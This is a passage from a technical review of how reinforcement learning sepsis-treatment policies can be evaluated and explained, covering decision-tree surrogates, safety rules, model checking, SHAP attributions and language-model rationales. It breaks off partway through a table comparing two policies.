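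One of these transitions changed the estimate by 29%. The patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply, but nobody had given any treatment. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and steady pressure before and after, so the specialist concluded that the low reading was a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant dip. The researchers replaced it with the last normal reading, 80 mm Hg. In another case, a patient suddenly became less conscious and the blood pressure worsened, but the record showed treatment only in the next step. The specialist attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier. After each correction, the method no longer flagged the transition.

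This result is useful because a doctor who read transitions at random would have been very unlikely to find these two among 6,863. But the evidence that the corrections were right is weaker. If the low reading was a real but harmless dip, the researchers replaced a true measurement with a false one. We would also expect the transition to lose influence once its blood pressure looked ordinary, whether or not the new value was correct. And the paper reports the specialist's conclusions for only two of the six transitions.

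Intensive-care records contain many odd readings, so a reviewer who looks for a fault in a flagged record will often find one. Reviewers may also be quicker to call a record an error if they know that removing it would raise the policy's estimated performance. A hospital could guard against this by mixing flagged records with randomly chosen ones and hiding whether each record raises or lowers the estimate.

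### Patients who are similar only on paper

Any comparison with past patients depends on what counts as similar. Matsson and Johansson's encoder learns similarity from doctors' decisions, so it tends to place patients close together if doctors treated them alike. This suits a model of doctors' behaviour, but it is a poor basis for predicting who will benefit. Doctors might withhold fluid from one patient because of heart failure and from another because he has already received plenty, and the two could respond very differently to another litre.

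Gottesman and colleagues instead asked their specialist how much weight to give each measurement. Mean arterial pressure, urine output and consciousness each received a weight of 15, lactate 10 and creatinine 3. These are reasonable clinical judgements that a hospital can inspect and dispute, but the state contained no diagnosis of heart disease. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues wrote that a clinician couldn't be expected to dose vasopressors well without knowing about a patient's heart condition and the previous 24 hours.

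Missing information can make a display of similar patients seriously misleading. Among the 1,000 past patients in the same recorded state as the man with pneumonia, 77.5% of those whose norepinephrine stayed the same survived, compared with 60% of those who got more. If the software showed his doctor ten typical cases from each group, about eight patients in the first group and six in the second would be survivors. The charts and outcomes would all be accurate, but the cases would come from the same unfair comparison as the Q-values. The man's skin is mottled, which the recorded state leaves out, and mottled patients did better with more of the drug.

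Influence analysis wouldn't catch this error. The estimate of 55 for leaving the dose unchanged comes from 600 equally weighted patients, and removing one who died raises it by only 0.26, or about half a percent. No patient would reach the 5% threshold, so the evaluation would appear reliable. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an evaluation can fail in ways their method won't detect. Checking one record at a time can also miss errors with a common source. If a faulty monitor affected twelve records and each changed the estimate by 4% in the same direction, none would be flagged, although together they might change it by nearly half.

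A doctor reading the charts may still notice things an algorithm can't. If nurses wrote about mottled skin in their notes, she might see that it was common among patients who got more norepinephrine and ask the developers to add it to the state. For this, reviewers would need to see the written notes as well as graphs of variables already in the model. It would also help to show them patients with similar measurements who received different treatments, because reviewers who see only patients treated alike can't learn why doctors chose differently for others.

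### Later uses and the missing clinical test

*Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* uses a decision tree to divide patients by a policy's estimated effect, and avoids splits whose estimates are too uncertain. In 14,971 patients with sepsis, it found groups with no apparent benefit, or possible harm, from a policy that looked better than the doctors' on average. For another policy, which used vasopressors more often, it estimated harm in three groups with high organ-failure scores. An intensive-care specialist had expected more vasopressor to be riskier for sicker patients, but this agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because confounding by severity could produce the same pattern.

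*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses a readable model of current practice to create the policy itself. As Matsson describes it, the new policy may choose only from the treatments doctors most often give in each state. This restriction makes the policy easier to evaluate and lets a doctor see that each recommendation has precedents. It also limits how far the policy can depart from current practice.

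*Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (2026) comes closer to justifying advice for an individual. It demonstrates software that uses prototypes to recommend interventions and estimate how following them would lower a patient's risk. The developers are still adding a way for medical staff to correct the prototypes. Corrections could make the prototypes more realistic, but even a realistic prototype wouldn't show that the intervention caused any improvement.

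Influence functions have spread to other fields, largely as a way to select training data. *CUPID* (2025) uses them to choose demonstrations for robots, and *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) uses an approximate version to choose which recorded attempts to use in reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) instead estimates how much individual experts influence a model's predictions. Applied to treatment policies, this approach could show whether a policy's estimated benefit depends on the habits of a few doctors.

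No published study appears to have tested prototype-based evaluation or influence analysis with practising clinicians outside the research teams. Such a test wouldn't require using a learned policy to treat anyone. Researchers could plant known errors in a copy of the records, give some doctors the flagged cases and others a random selection, and count how many errors each group found and how many sound records it rejected. They could also include a policy whose estimate was wrong because of a hidden cause such as mottled skin, to see whether reading accurate charts made doctors more confident in it.

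## Rules, decision trees and formal checks

A past case can show how doctors treated one patient like the man with pneumonia, but a hospital deciding whether to approve a policy needs to know what it will recommend for everyone else. Rules can describe this, and researchers have used them in three ways. They have fitted rules to existing policies, trained new policies that consist of readable rules, and written safety requirements to check policies against.

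### Extracting a tree from a trained policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg, that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for turning a neural network policy into a tree:

1. Run the trained policy and record the states it reaches and its action in each.
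2. Draw a sample of these states, favouring those where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, record what the original policy would have done in each state the tree reaches, add these examples to the data, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performs best. Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the original policy would have avoided, and the tree can't learn to recover without examples from those states.

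The sampling weight of a state is the gap between its value and the Q-value of its worst action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The best option for the man with pneumonia is worth 35.64. If the worst of the 25 possible doses is worth −20, his state has a weight of 55.64, the difference between the two. For a recovering patient whose doses are all worth between 88 and 90, the weight is 2. The program therefore samples the man's state about 28 times as often as the recovering patient's.

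Bastani and colleagues prove that judging a decision tree by how often it agrees with the original policy can favour the wrong tree. In their example, one policy departs from the original at very few steps but earns no reward, while another departs much more often and earns nearly all the available reward. A decision tree for sepsis treatment could similarly match the original policy for thousands of stable patients but fail during the few hours when the dose matters most.

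On three simple control tasks, including a version of the video game Pong, VIPER's trees performed perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes. They were about a tenth of the size of trees from an earlier method that ignored how serious each error was. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can't work through the deeper trees. A tree with 999 nodes has 500 endpoints, each giving a recommendation. A doctor could follow one patient's path through perhaps nine or ten questions, but a hospital committee could hardly review all 500 recommendations.

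VIPER is also harder to use in medicine than in games, because step 4 requires letting the tree choose treatments. Developers must either simulate patients or fit the tree only to states that resulted from doctors' treatment. The weights are also questionable, because the lowest Q-value in a state often belongs to a dose that few similar patients received. Conservative Q-learning lowers such values on purpose, so a large weight may partly reflect how rare a dose is, even if the dose isn't dangerous.

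### Ninety percent agreement over 18 decisions

If a decision tree matches a sepsis policy on 90% of decisions and its errors are independent, it will match all 18 decisions of a 72-hour course in about 15% of courses (0.9^18). To match every decision in 90% of courses, the tree would have to match the policy on 99.4% of individual decisions.

The tree's errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all fell on the same tenth of patients, the tree would differ from the policy at every step for those patients and never for the rest. These would probably be patients with unusual combinations of measurements, whose doctors may most need an explanation. Developers should therefore report the overall agreement, how many whole courses of treatment match, and which patients account for the mismatches.

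How much a mismatch between the decision tree and the neural network matters depends on how the hospital uses the tree. If it keeps the network and displays the tree as an explanation, the software can compare the two before each recommendation and withhold the explanation when they differ. This partly answers Rudin's objection that users can't tell when an approximate explanation is wrong. However, the two can recommend the same dose for different reasons. The tree may recommend norepinephrine because of a patient's lactate when the network was responding mainly to his previous dose.

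If the hospital discards the network and uses the tree, the explanation is exact, because the tree alone produces the recommendation. But the tree is a new policy, so the value estimated for the network doesn't apply to it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) warns that a tree fitted to explain an optimal policy may not perform as well as the original.

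Newer work on games measures both agreement and performance. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees and two kinds of regression model to game-playing policies, and the trees generally did best. One of the Ms. Pac-Man policies took the same action throughout, so a surrogate could agree with it perfectly and still be useless as a guide to playing the game.

### Policies that are readable from the start

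Grand-Clément and colleagues avoided surrogates by searching only among policies that are trees at every step. They used records of 807 COVID-19 patients at a New York medical centre to look for a rule for allocating ventilators during a shortage. In simulations, their tree reduced excess deaths by up to 25% compared with New York State's official guidelines or first come, first served. They also wanted a readable rule for an ethical reason. Age strongly predicts death from COVID-19, but ethicists disagree about whether triage should consider it, and people can only debate this if they can see whether the rule uses age.

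Requiring a policy to be a decision tree makes the mathematics harder. Ordinarily, the best action depends only on the patient's present state. A small tree has to give some patients in different states the same treatment, so the best action for a group depends on which patients are in it, and so on their initial states and past treatment. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the best tree policy may have to depend on patients' history, and they settled for good trees that don't use it.

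Other researchers start from what doctors already do. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, learned trees that predict doctors' decisions, with no reward involved. At each branching point, a patient goes right with probability

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here, x contains the patient's measurements and a summary of earlier visits, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts any number into a probability. Each endpoint gives a probability for every action, an updated summary for the next visit and a prediction of the patient's next measurements. The program starts with one question and tries splitting each endpoint in two. It keeps a split only if it improves predictions for patients held back from training.

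To draw a readable tree, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight at each branching point, so each branch depends on a single measurement. This can change a patient's path. Suppose lactate has a weight of 1.2 and creatinine a weight of 1, and a patient's lactate is half a standard deviation below average while his creatinine is one standard deviation above. If b is zero, the full calculation gives −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so he goes right with a probability of 60%. The drawn tree uses only lactate and sends him left. The drawing is therefore a surrogate for the trained tree, and developers should check how often the two disagree.

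Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions. POETREE scored 8.3 out of 10, an ordinary tree that ignored patients' history scored 9.3, and a neural network with a ranking of its inputs scored 0.3. POETREE also predicted doctors' decisions slightly better than the network, but neither was very accurate. POETREE's AUROC was 62% and the network's 59% for brain scans in patients with possible Alzheimer's disease, and 68% and 67% for antibiotics in intensive care. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a case where doctors ordered the scan or drug than to one where they didn't, so guessing would achieve 50%.

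Pace and colleagues also used the tree to flag possible mistakes by doctors. In 8.4% of visits, the model gave a 90% probability that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor didn't. Even when a model is well calibrated, its 90% predictions will be wrong about one time in ten, and some doctors presumably had reasons that the data don't contain. The flagged visits may be worth reviewing, but the model alone can't show that anyone made a mistake.

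Trees of this kind did much worse on sepsis, where there are 25 possible doses instead of a yes-or-no decision. In the comparison by Matsson and colleagues, they had an AUROC of 77.0%, against 95.7% for a neural network. An ordinary tree given only the previous dose reached 90.6%. Doctors often repeat a dose, so a model can score well by predicting the same dose again. The previous dose was less predictive early in treatment and in patients whose condition was changing quickly, which is when a doctor is most likely to want an explanation.

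### Recommending what most doctors do

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* turns a decision tree of doctors' behaviour into a policy. Each leaf of the tree groups patients whom doctors treated similarly. Suppose that in one group, 50% of patients received a low dose of norepinephrine, 30% received none and 20% received a high dose. The simplest policy always recommends the low dose. A version that allows the two most common options would choose the low dose 62.5% of the time and none 37.5% of the time. Another version picks whichever of the common options had the best average outcome.

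The researchers tested these policies on up to 24 hours of treatment in 11,482 patients with sepsis. They repeated the analysis with 50 random splits of the data, each with a test set of 2,297 patients. The reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death.

| Policy | Estimated value (middle half of the 50 results) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
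| Most common treatment | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

Random treatment had the highest estimated value, which is a good reason to ignore any row with a tiny effective sample size. Among the learned policies, the one using the three most common treatments has the best-supported result. Its advantage over clinicians is 3.5 points, equivalent to less than two percentage points of survival.

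In 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the effective sample size for the simplest policy was 406 out of an average of 779, compared with 3 to 7 for reinforcement learning. The policy's estimated benefit was 1.8 points on a disease-activity scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. A rheumatologist can also check the tree fairly easily, for example by judging whether it is sensible that patients who change treatment while on one common type of drug usually add a second drug to it.

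But a common choice isn't necessarily a good one. Doctors left the dose unchanged for 600 of the 1,000 patients in the norepinephrine example, so this method would recommend leaving it unchanged for everyone, and 330 patients would die instead of 295. The doctors did well because they made exceptions for patients with mottled skin, which a policy of following the majority would remove. The researchers acknowledge that they assume no unmeasured confounding.

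### Delphi's mixture of rules and a network

Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi*, combined a neural network for sepsis treatment with two sets of rules. Physicians supplied rules from clinical guidelines, and the program extracted others from the behaviour of a Q-learning network, discarding any that rarely applied. One example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, the program scores "low blood pressure" at 0.9 and "high lactate" at 0.7. It multiplies the two scores together and by the rule's learned weight of 0.8 to get a support of 0.504 for that dose.

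The final choice depends on both this support and the network's Q-values, so a doctor can inspect the rules and still not know why the software chose the dose. The rules contribute a weighted score, not a hard limit, and a large enough difference in Q-values could presumably override them, although Tao and colleagues call them "guardrails".

On past records, Delphi had an estimated value of 1.47 under weighted importance sampling, compared with 0.91 without the rules and 0.94 for the AI Clinician. But when the researchers averaged the estimate over 100 random resamplings of the data, Delphi scored 0.78, below the 0.87 for a version of the AI Clinician with 100 states. The doubly robust estimates also appeared unstable. When Tao and colleagues regrouped the patients into six categories for a competing method, its score rose from about 0.7 to 3.02, more than twice Delphi's. They interpret this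 as support for cautious treatment, but an estimate that changes so much with the grouping is weak evidence for either method.

Eight intensive-care physicians also rated decisions for 50 patients, without knowing which came from Delphi and which from the patients' own doctors. They gave Delphi's decisions 5.01 out of 7 for safety, compared with 4.54 for the doctors', and would have adopted 84% of Delphi's decisions and 78% of the doctors'. In another comparison, they gave Delphi's advice, with explanations, 4.8 for understandability, and unexplained advice from a reinforcement learning policy 4.5. The gap is small, perhaps because intensive-care doctors already understand what a dose of norepinephrine is for. The physicians' most common reason for rejecting Delphi's advice was that it had left out key factors (30%).

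### Safety rules for the AI Clinician

A hospital may care more about whether a policy will ever do something plainly dangerous than about how it makes ordinary decisions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) sets out four rules for the AI Clinician, based on expert opinion and published research. Two of the rules use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

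| Unsafe decision | When the rule applies (pressures in mm Hg) | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | 54% of 661 |
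| Maximum fluid dose | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 37% of 9,409 |

Across 984,269 recorded decisions, clinicians broke a rule 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error. Its violations fell to 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians' but still 1.9% of all decisions.

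Software could prevent the remaining violations by blocking any recommendation that breaks a rule, but whether this is desirable depends on the rules. Clinicians broke the first rule more often than they followed it, particularly with patients who had low lactate and little organ failure. The clinicians may have knowingly tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions were probably deliberate, and that the data may include dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. They also didn't measure whether patients did worse after a violation, so a lower count isn't direct evidence of less harm.

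Even so, these rules are probably the easiest kind of safety evidence for a doctor to assess. She can disagree with a threshold, and a hospital can add its own rules, such as one about giving fluid to patients with heart failure. But the rules only exclude extreme decisions. The man with pneumonia has a mean arterial pressure of 66, so none of them helps his doctor choose between norepinephrine and fluid.

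### Testing statements about a whole course of treatment

Festor and colleagues checked one decision at a time, but *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks whole courses of treatment. The COOL-MC tool combines a trained policy with a mathematical model of patients. Gross used the ICU-Sepsis model, which has 716 patient states and 25 actions. Its developers built it from about 17,000 MIMIC-III records using the AI Clinician's method.

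Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only the patient's response remains uncertain. The model then becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. COOL-MC builds the chain by starting with a newly admitted patient, looking up the policy's action, adding every state that could follow, and repeating this for each new state.

Gross illustrates the calculation with a tiny model. A first treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. From there, further treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8. Overall survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. The other available first treatment leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so survival under a policy that chose it would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. A program called a model checker does the same calculation for hundreds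 of states. It can also find the best and worst results that any policy could achieve.

In the sepsis model, these limits were 87.51% and 63.3% survival. The policy that Gross trained reached 87.51%, as expected, because it first learned to imitate the best policy and then trained under a "shield", a program that replaced any inferior action. The checker can also calculate how the policy would treat patients, which is more useful. About 54% of patients would at some point receive the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor, 10% would receive the maximum of both, and 22% would survive without ever receiving either. An intensive-care doctor can judge whether these figures are reasonable without understanding the neural network.

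COOL-MC can also remove or shuffle each of the policy's 47 inputs to show which ones matter. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose and gives too little weight to the patient's condition, so it might fail where dose and condition are less closely linked. That warning is useful, but the network receives only 716 fixed sets of averages, and the previous dose may simply be a convenient way to tell them apart. Testing the policy on individual patients' measurements could help distinguish these explanations.

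### The cost in estimated value

The scales in this table differ, so the values are comparable only within a row.

| Approach | Estimated value | What a clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree (Bastani and colleagues) | Same as the original policy in three control tasks | Each path, or the whole tree if it is small |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1, against 89.3 for deep Q-learning | The tree, and how many doctors chose each treatment |
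| Delphi (Tao and colleagues) | 1.47 with rules, 0.91 without | Which rules applied, but not the network's part in the decision |
| Safety penalties (Festor and colleagues) | 90 with penalties, 99.5 without | Whether the rules are sensible and how often the policy breaks them |
| Model checking (Gross) | No change, since checking doesn't alter the policy | Whether the policy meets a stated requirement in the model |

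The readable policy in the second row appears to score about 14 points lower than deep Q-learning, but the deep Q-learning estimate rests on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The 9.5-point drop with the safety penalties is just as hard to interpret because, as Festor and colleagues point out, the lower value includes the penalties themselves, so it would fall somewhat even if just as many patients survived. Scoring both policies with the original reward would have isolated the effect on survival. The values are also hard to believe. If the scale still runs from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies, and the clinicians' value of 0 means that about half of their patients do.

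There is thus no good evidence that readable or restricted policies cost lives, and none that they are free.

### From the model to the patient

Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with the uncertain estimates from importance sampling, but the probabilities in the model being checked are also estimated from records. In the norepinephrine example, a model checker would compute exactly 77.5% survival for the policy of never raising the dose, although the true figure is 67%.

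The worst-case figure has a similar problem. It is hard to believe that 63.3% of septic patients would survive the most harmful possible doses at every step. Doctors rarely treat patients that badly, so the records contain little information about how many would die. Gross notes that the model's developers intended it for comparing algorithms, not guiding medical practice.

Bastani and colleagues had already run into the same limit with Pong. They could prove that small changes in the input wouldn't alter a tree's action in the Atari version, because that depends only on the tree. To prove that a tree never loses, they needed a toy version whose physics they knew completely. Even there, their first attempt found a shot that the tree would miss. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, an option with no equivalent in intensive care.

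Proofs about a treatment policy are most trustworthy when they don't depend on how patients respond. For example, a hospital could prove that a decision tree never recommends the maximum vasopressor dose when mean arterial pressure is above 95 mmHg, and the proof would hold even if the tree was learned from poor records. The check should use the measurements that the software will receive at the bedside. A model with 716 states represents each group of patients by its average, so a group with an average pressure of 90 may include patients at 100, whom a check on the averages would miss.

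## Feature attributions and written rationales

To explain a single recommendation, such as giving a patient more norepinephrine now, developers often use feature attributions, which divide the policy's score among the patient's measurements. Some now have a language model write out reasons in sentences instead. Both methods are meant to show the doctor why the software recommends this treatment for this patient, which a proof about the whole policy doesn't do.

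### Dividing a Q-value among three measurements

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's winnings among its members. For a treatment policy, the measurements are the members and the Q-value is what they divide. The program hides some measurements, averages the Q-value over the values they might have had, and then reveals them one at a time. A measurement's share is the average change when the program reveals it, taken over every possible order:

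φᵢ = Σ over C of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(C with i) − v(C))

Here n is the number of measurements, C is any set of them that leaves out measurement i, and v(C) is the average Q-value when only the measurements in C are known.

Suppose the network uses only mean arterial pressure, lactate and age, and round the man's Q-value for more norepinephrine from 35.64 to 36.

| Known measurements | Average Q-value |
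|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Blood pressure | 46 |
| Lactate | 40 |
| Age | 52 |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 34 |
| Blood pressure and age | 48 |
| Lactate and age | 42 |
| All three | 36 |

Revealing his blood pressure lowers the Q-value by 4 if his lactate is still hidden and by 6 if it isn't. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so blood pressure's share is the average, −5. The same method gives lactate −11 and age +2. Adding the three shares to 50 gives 50 − 5 − 11 + 2 = 36.

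A high lactate is mostly a sign that the man is very ill, which lowers the value of every treatment, so the −11 for lactate is not a reason against norepinephrine, though a doctor might read it as one. Suppose that the Q-value for fluid starts from an average of 49, with shares of −9 for blood pressure, −11 for lactate and +2 for age, which gives 31. Because Shapley values are linear, we can subtract one treatment's shares from the other's. Blood pressure then accounts for 4 of the 5 points between the two treatments, and lactate for none. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) includes linearity among the four axioms it uses to derive Shapley values. Developers who want to explain a choice should therefore divide the gap between the best two options among the features, not the Q-value of the chosen treatment.

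### What the shares leave out

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that dividing a value function's output into shares for each feature of the state explains neither an agent's behaviour nor its performance. In one example, an agent crosses a small grid where going north is always best. In a square far from the goal, its north–south position gets a share of −0.5, although knowing that position would change neither its move nor its reward. Similarly, a chart of these shares could show a large bar for lactate even if the policy gave every patient the same dose.

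One proposal is to measure how much worse the agent would do if it had to act without a given feature. This is straightforward in simulation, but in a hospital it would require off-policy evaluation of a new policy for every set of measurements withheld from the agent.

The SHAP package also treats measurements as independent when it fills in the hidden ones. It may therefore combine one patient's mean arterial pressure with a lower systolic pressure from another patient. This combination is physically impossible, but the network's output for it still affects the shares.

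Most attributions cover a single time step. If the state contains only current values, a lactate of 4 gets the same attribution whether it has fallen from 8 or risen from 2. The Q-value also assumes particular treatments over the following days, which the attribution chart doesn't show.

The shares also can't show whether the treatment helps. Mottled skin isn't an input in the norepinephrine example, so it gets no share. The other shares still add up to the full Q-value, so the chart looks complete even though it omits the most important fact.

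In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to a policy that sets a daily steroid dose and to clinicians' own dosing. Sex, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate were among the most influential factors for both. But the policy gave steroids to 22% of patients from other hospitals on the first day, whereas clinicians gave them to 47%. The ranking of factors doesn't explain this difference, because it is nearly the same for both. It does raise the useful question of why a patient's sex should matter so much to a steroid dose.

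The values behind this policy also look wrong. Survival earned a reward of 1, death earned −1, and smaller rewards could add at most 0.15 a day for seven days. Since 38.6% of the patients in the development database died, the clinicians' average return could hardly have exceeded 1.28, but fitted Q-evaluation estimated it at 1.84. That estimate is impossible unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, and readers could not detect such a problem from a sensible-looking list of vital signs. Zhang and colleagues caution that SHAP explains the learned policy and isn't evidence of causal treatment effects.

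### Warning against a drug

A single Q-value also mixes benefits with harms. Antimicrobial drugs are essential in sepsis, but many can damage the kidneys. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes a system that estimates benefit and safety separately. For each of these drugs, it predicts the risk of eight outcomes, including death, dialysis and septic shock. It warns staff when a patient's condition passes a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs, instead of recommending which drug to give.

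A doctor can probably do more with "this drug carries a high risk of dialysis" than with a list of feature attributions, because she can weigh that risk against the need to treat the infection. The predictions were fairly accurate, with an AUROC of 0.923 for dialysis and 0.852 for death in intensive care. AUROC measures how well the system separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so these figures don't show that avoiding the drug would lower a patient's risk.

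The case for warnings comes from Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. To identify the best of 25 treatments, developers need to know how all of them would turn out. To warn against one, they only need enough similar patients who received it and did badly. The researchers train a value function, Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death, zero for everything else and no discount. A policy is then safe in their sense if

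π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment's Q_D is −0.8, at least 80% of such patients would die after receiving it, even with the best possible care afterwards, and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Using records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival.

Warnings need less data than recommendations but are just as vulnerable to confounding. In the norepinephrine example, a warning system would advise against a drug that saves lives.

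### A rationale written after the choice

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and fluids and vasopressors together. A reinforcement learning policy makes the choice by default. Two other models predict treatments from patients' measurements, and if either predicts fluids or a vasopressor with enough confidence, that prediction overrides the policy's choice.

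A language model then writes the justification. It receives the patient's state and position among clusters of similar patients, the chosen treatment, and relevant passages from an expert-curated collection on sepsis. As described, the prompt includes neither the Q-values nor which of the three models chose the treatment. A doctor could therefore read that a vasopressor was the right response to low blood pressure without learning that the reinforcement learning policy had recommended something else.

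Kumar and colleagues call the rationales "clinically sound" and give two samples. One cites low blood pressure and raised lactate to justify a vasopressor, and the other cites stable vital signs and normal lactate to justify waiting. The researchers report no ratings by doctors, no comparison of the text with the policy's calculations, and no test of whether the text changed what doctors prescribed. The system's 83% accuracy measures how well its treatments matched the recorded ones, not the quality of its explanations.

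Both samples read like a textbook, as we would expect from a language model that was given the answer and some textbook passages. If a programming error had made the software recommend fluid for the man with pneumonia, the language model could have cited his raised lactate, and if the error had made it recommend norepinephrine, the model could have cited his low blood pressure. Either justification would sound reasonable and rest on true facts, so it wouldn't help his doctor notice the error.

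The researchers also set the language model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to 4.7. The usual setting is about 1 or less. If 4.7 isn't a misprint, the model could generate a quite different justification for the same patient and treatment on each run.

### A language model that proposes the treatment

R-LLMC, the sepsis policy in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, gives a language model a part in the decision itself. It repeats these steps every four hours:

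1. A language model trained to imitate doctors' recorded choices reads 20 labelled measurements, such as a lactate of 1.1 marked "normal". It gives a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.
2. The program draws eight candidates at random according to those probabilities.
3. A separate network, trained on survival, makes two estimates of each candidate's value. The program drops candidates whose estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none.
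4. The program recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value, using the lower of its two estimates.
5. A separately trained language model receives the chosen treatment and writes a rationale for it.

Importance sampling needs the policy's probability for each recorded dose. Free text doesn't supply this, so R-LLMC's developers restrict the first model's output to valid dose levels and calculate the exact probability of each combination. Let F(a) be the total probability of dose a and every dose ranked below it, and F⁻(a) the same total without a. With N candidates, the probability of recommending a is

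π(a) = F(a)ᴺ − F⁻(a)ᴺ

Suppose the language model gives three doses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the value network ranks them in the opposite order. The policy then chooses the least likely dose whenever it appears among the eight candidates, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A policy that starts by imitating doctors can therefore end up far from what they do. This partly explains R-LLMC's very small effective sample size, although even a numerical model that only imitated doctors had an effective sample size of just 2.5 out of 500 patients.

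The developers trained R-LLMC on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 500 others. Survival was worth 1 and death −1.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model without extra training | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Same selection, with a numerical model proposing doses | 0.880 | 0.711 |

R-LLMC's advantage over doctors on the doubly robust estimate was 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Ignoring the discount, that means about 11 more survivors per 100 patients, which is hard to believe because only 15 per 100 in this group died. The advantage was 0.118 on fitted Q-evaluation, but that method underestimated the doctors' average recorded outcome by 0.1. In 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the advantage fell to 0.058, and the confidence interval included zero.

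The last row of the table suggests that the language model doesn't improve the treatment. The developers accept this and say that it contributes by keeping the policy's inputs and outputs in clinical terms. In their illustration of the interface, R-LLMC recommends continuing a high volume of fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid. A reviewer who sees all this information on one screen can lower the dose.

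The rationale still comes after the choice, and the developers say it doesn't describe how the software chose. They tested it on 1,000 decisions and found, for example, that it mentioned shock more often when lactate was higher. This is evidence that the text matches the measurements on the screen, but not that those measurements led to the dose. The training examples also came from explanations by another language model with access to each patient's outcome. The developers removed the outcomes but acknowledge that some hindsight may remain.

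### Changing the supposed reason

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the supposed reason and see whether the recommendation changes. Ren and Liao (2026) did this with two sepsis policies in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They set each patient's lactate to the same value throughout a 24-hour window, left everything else unchanged, and repeated this for 15 values.

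| | MedDT (imitates doctors and sees past doses) | HCT-RL (doesn't see past doses) |
|---|---|---|
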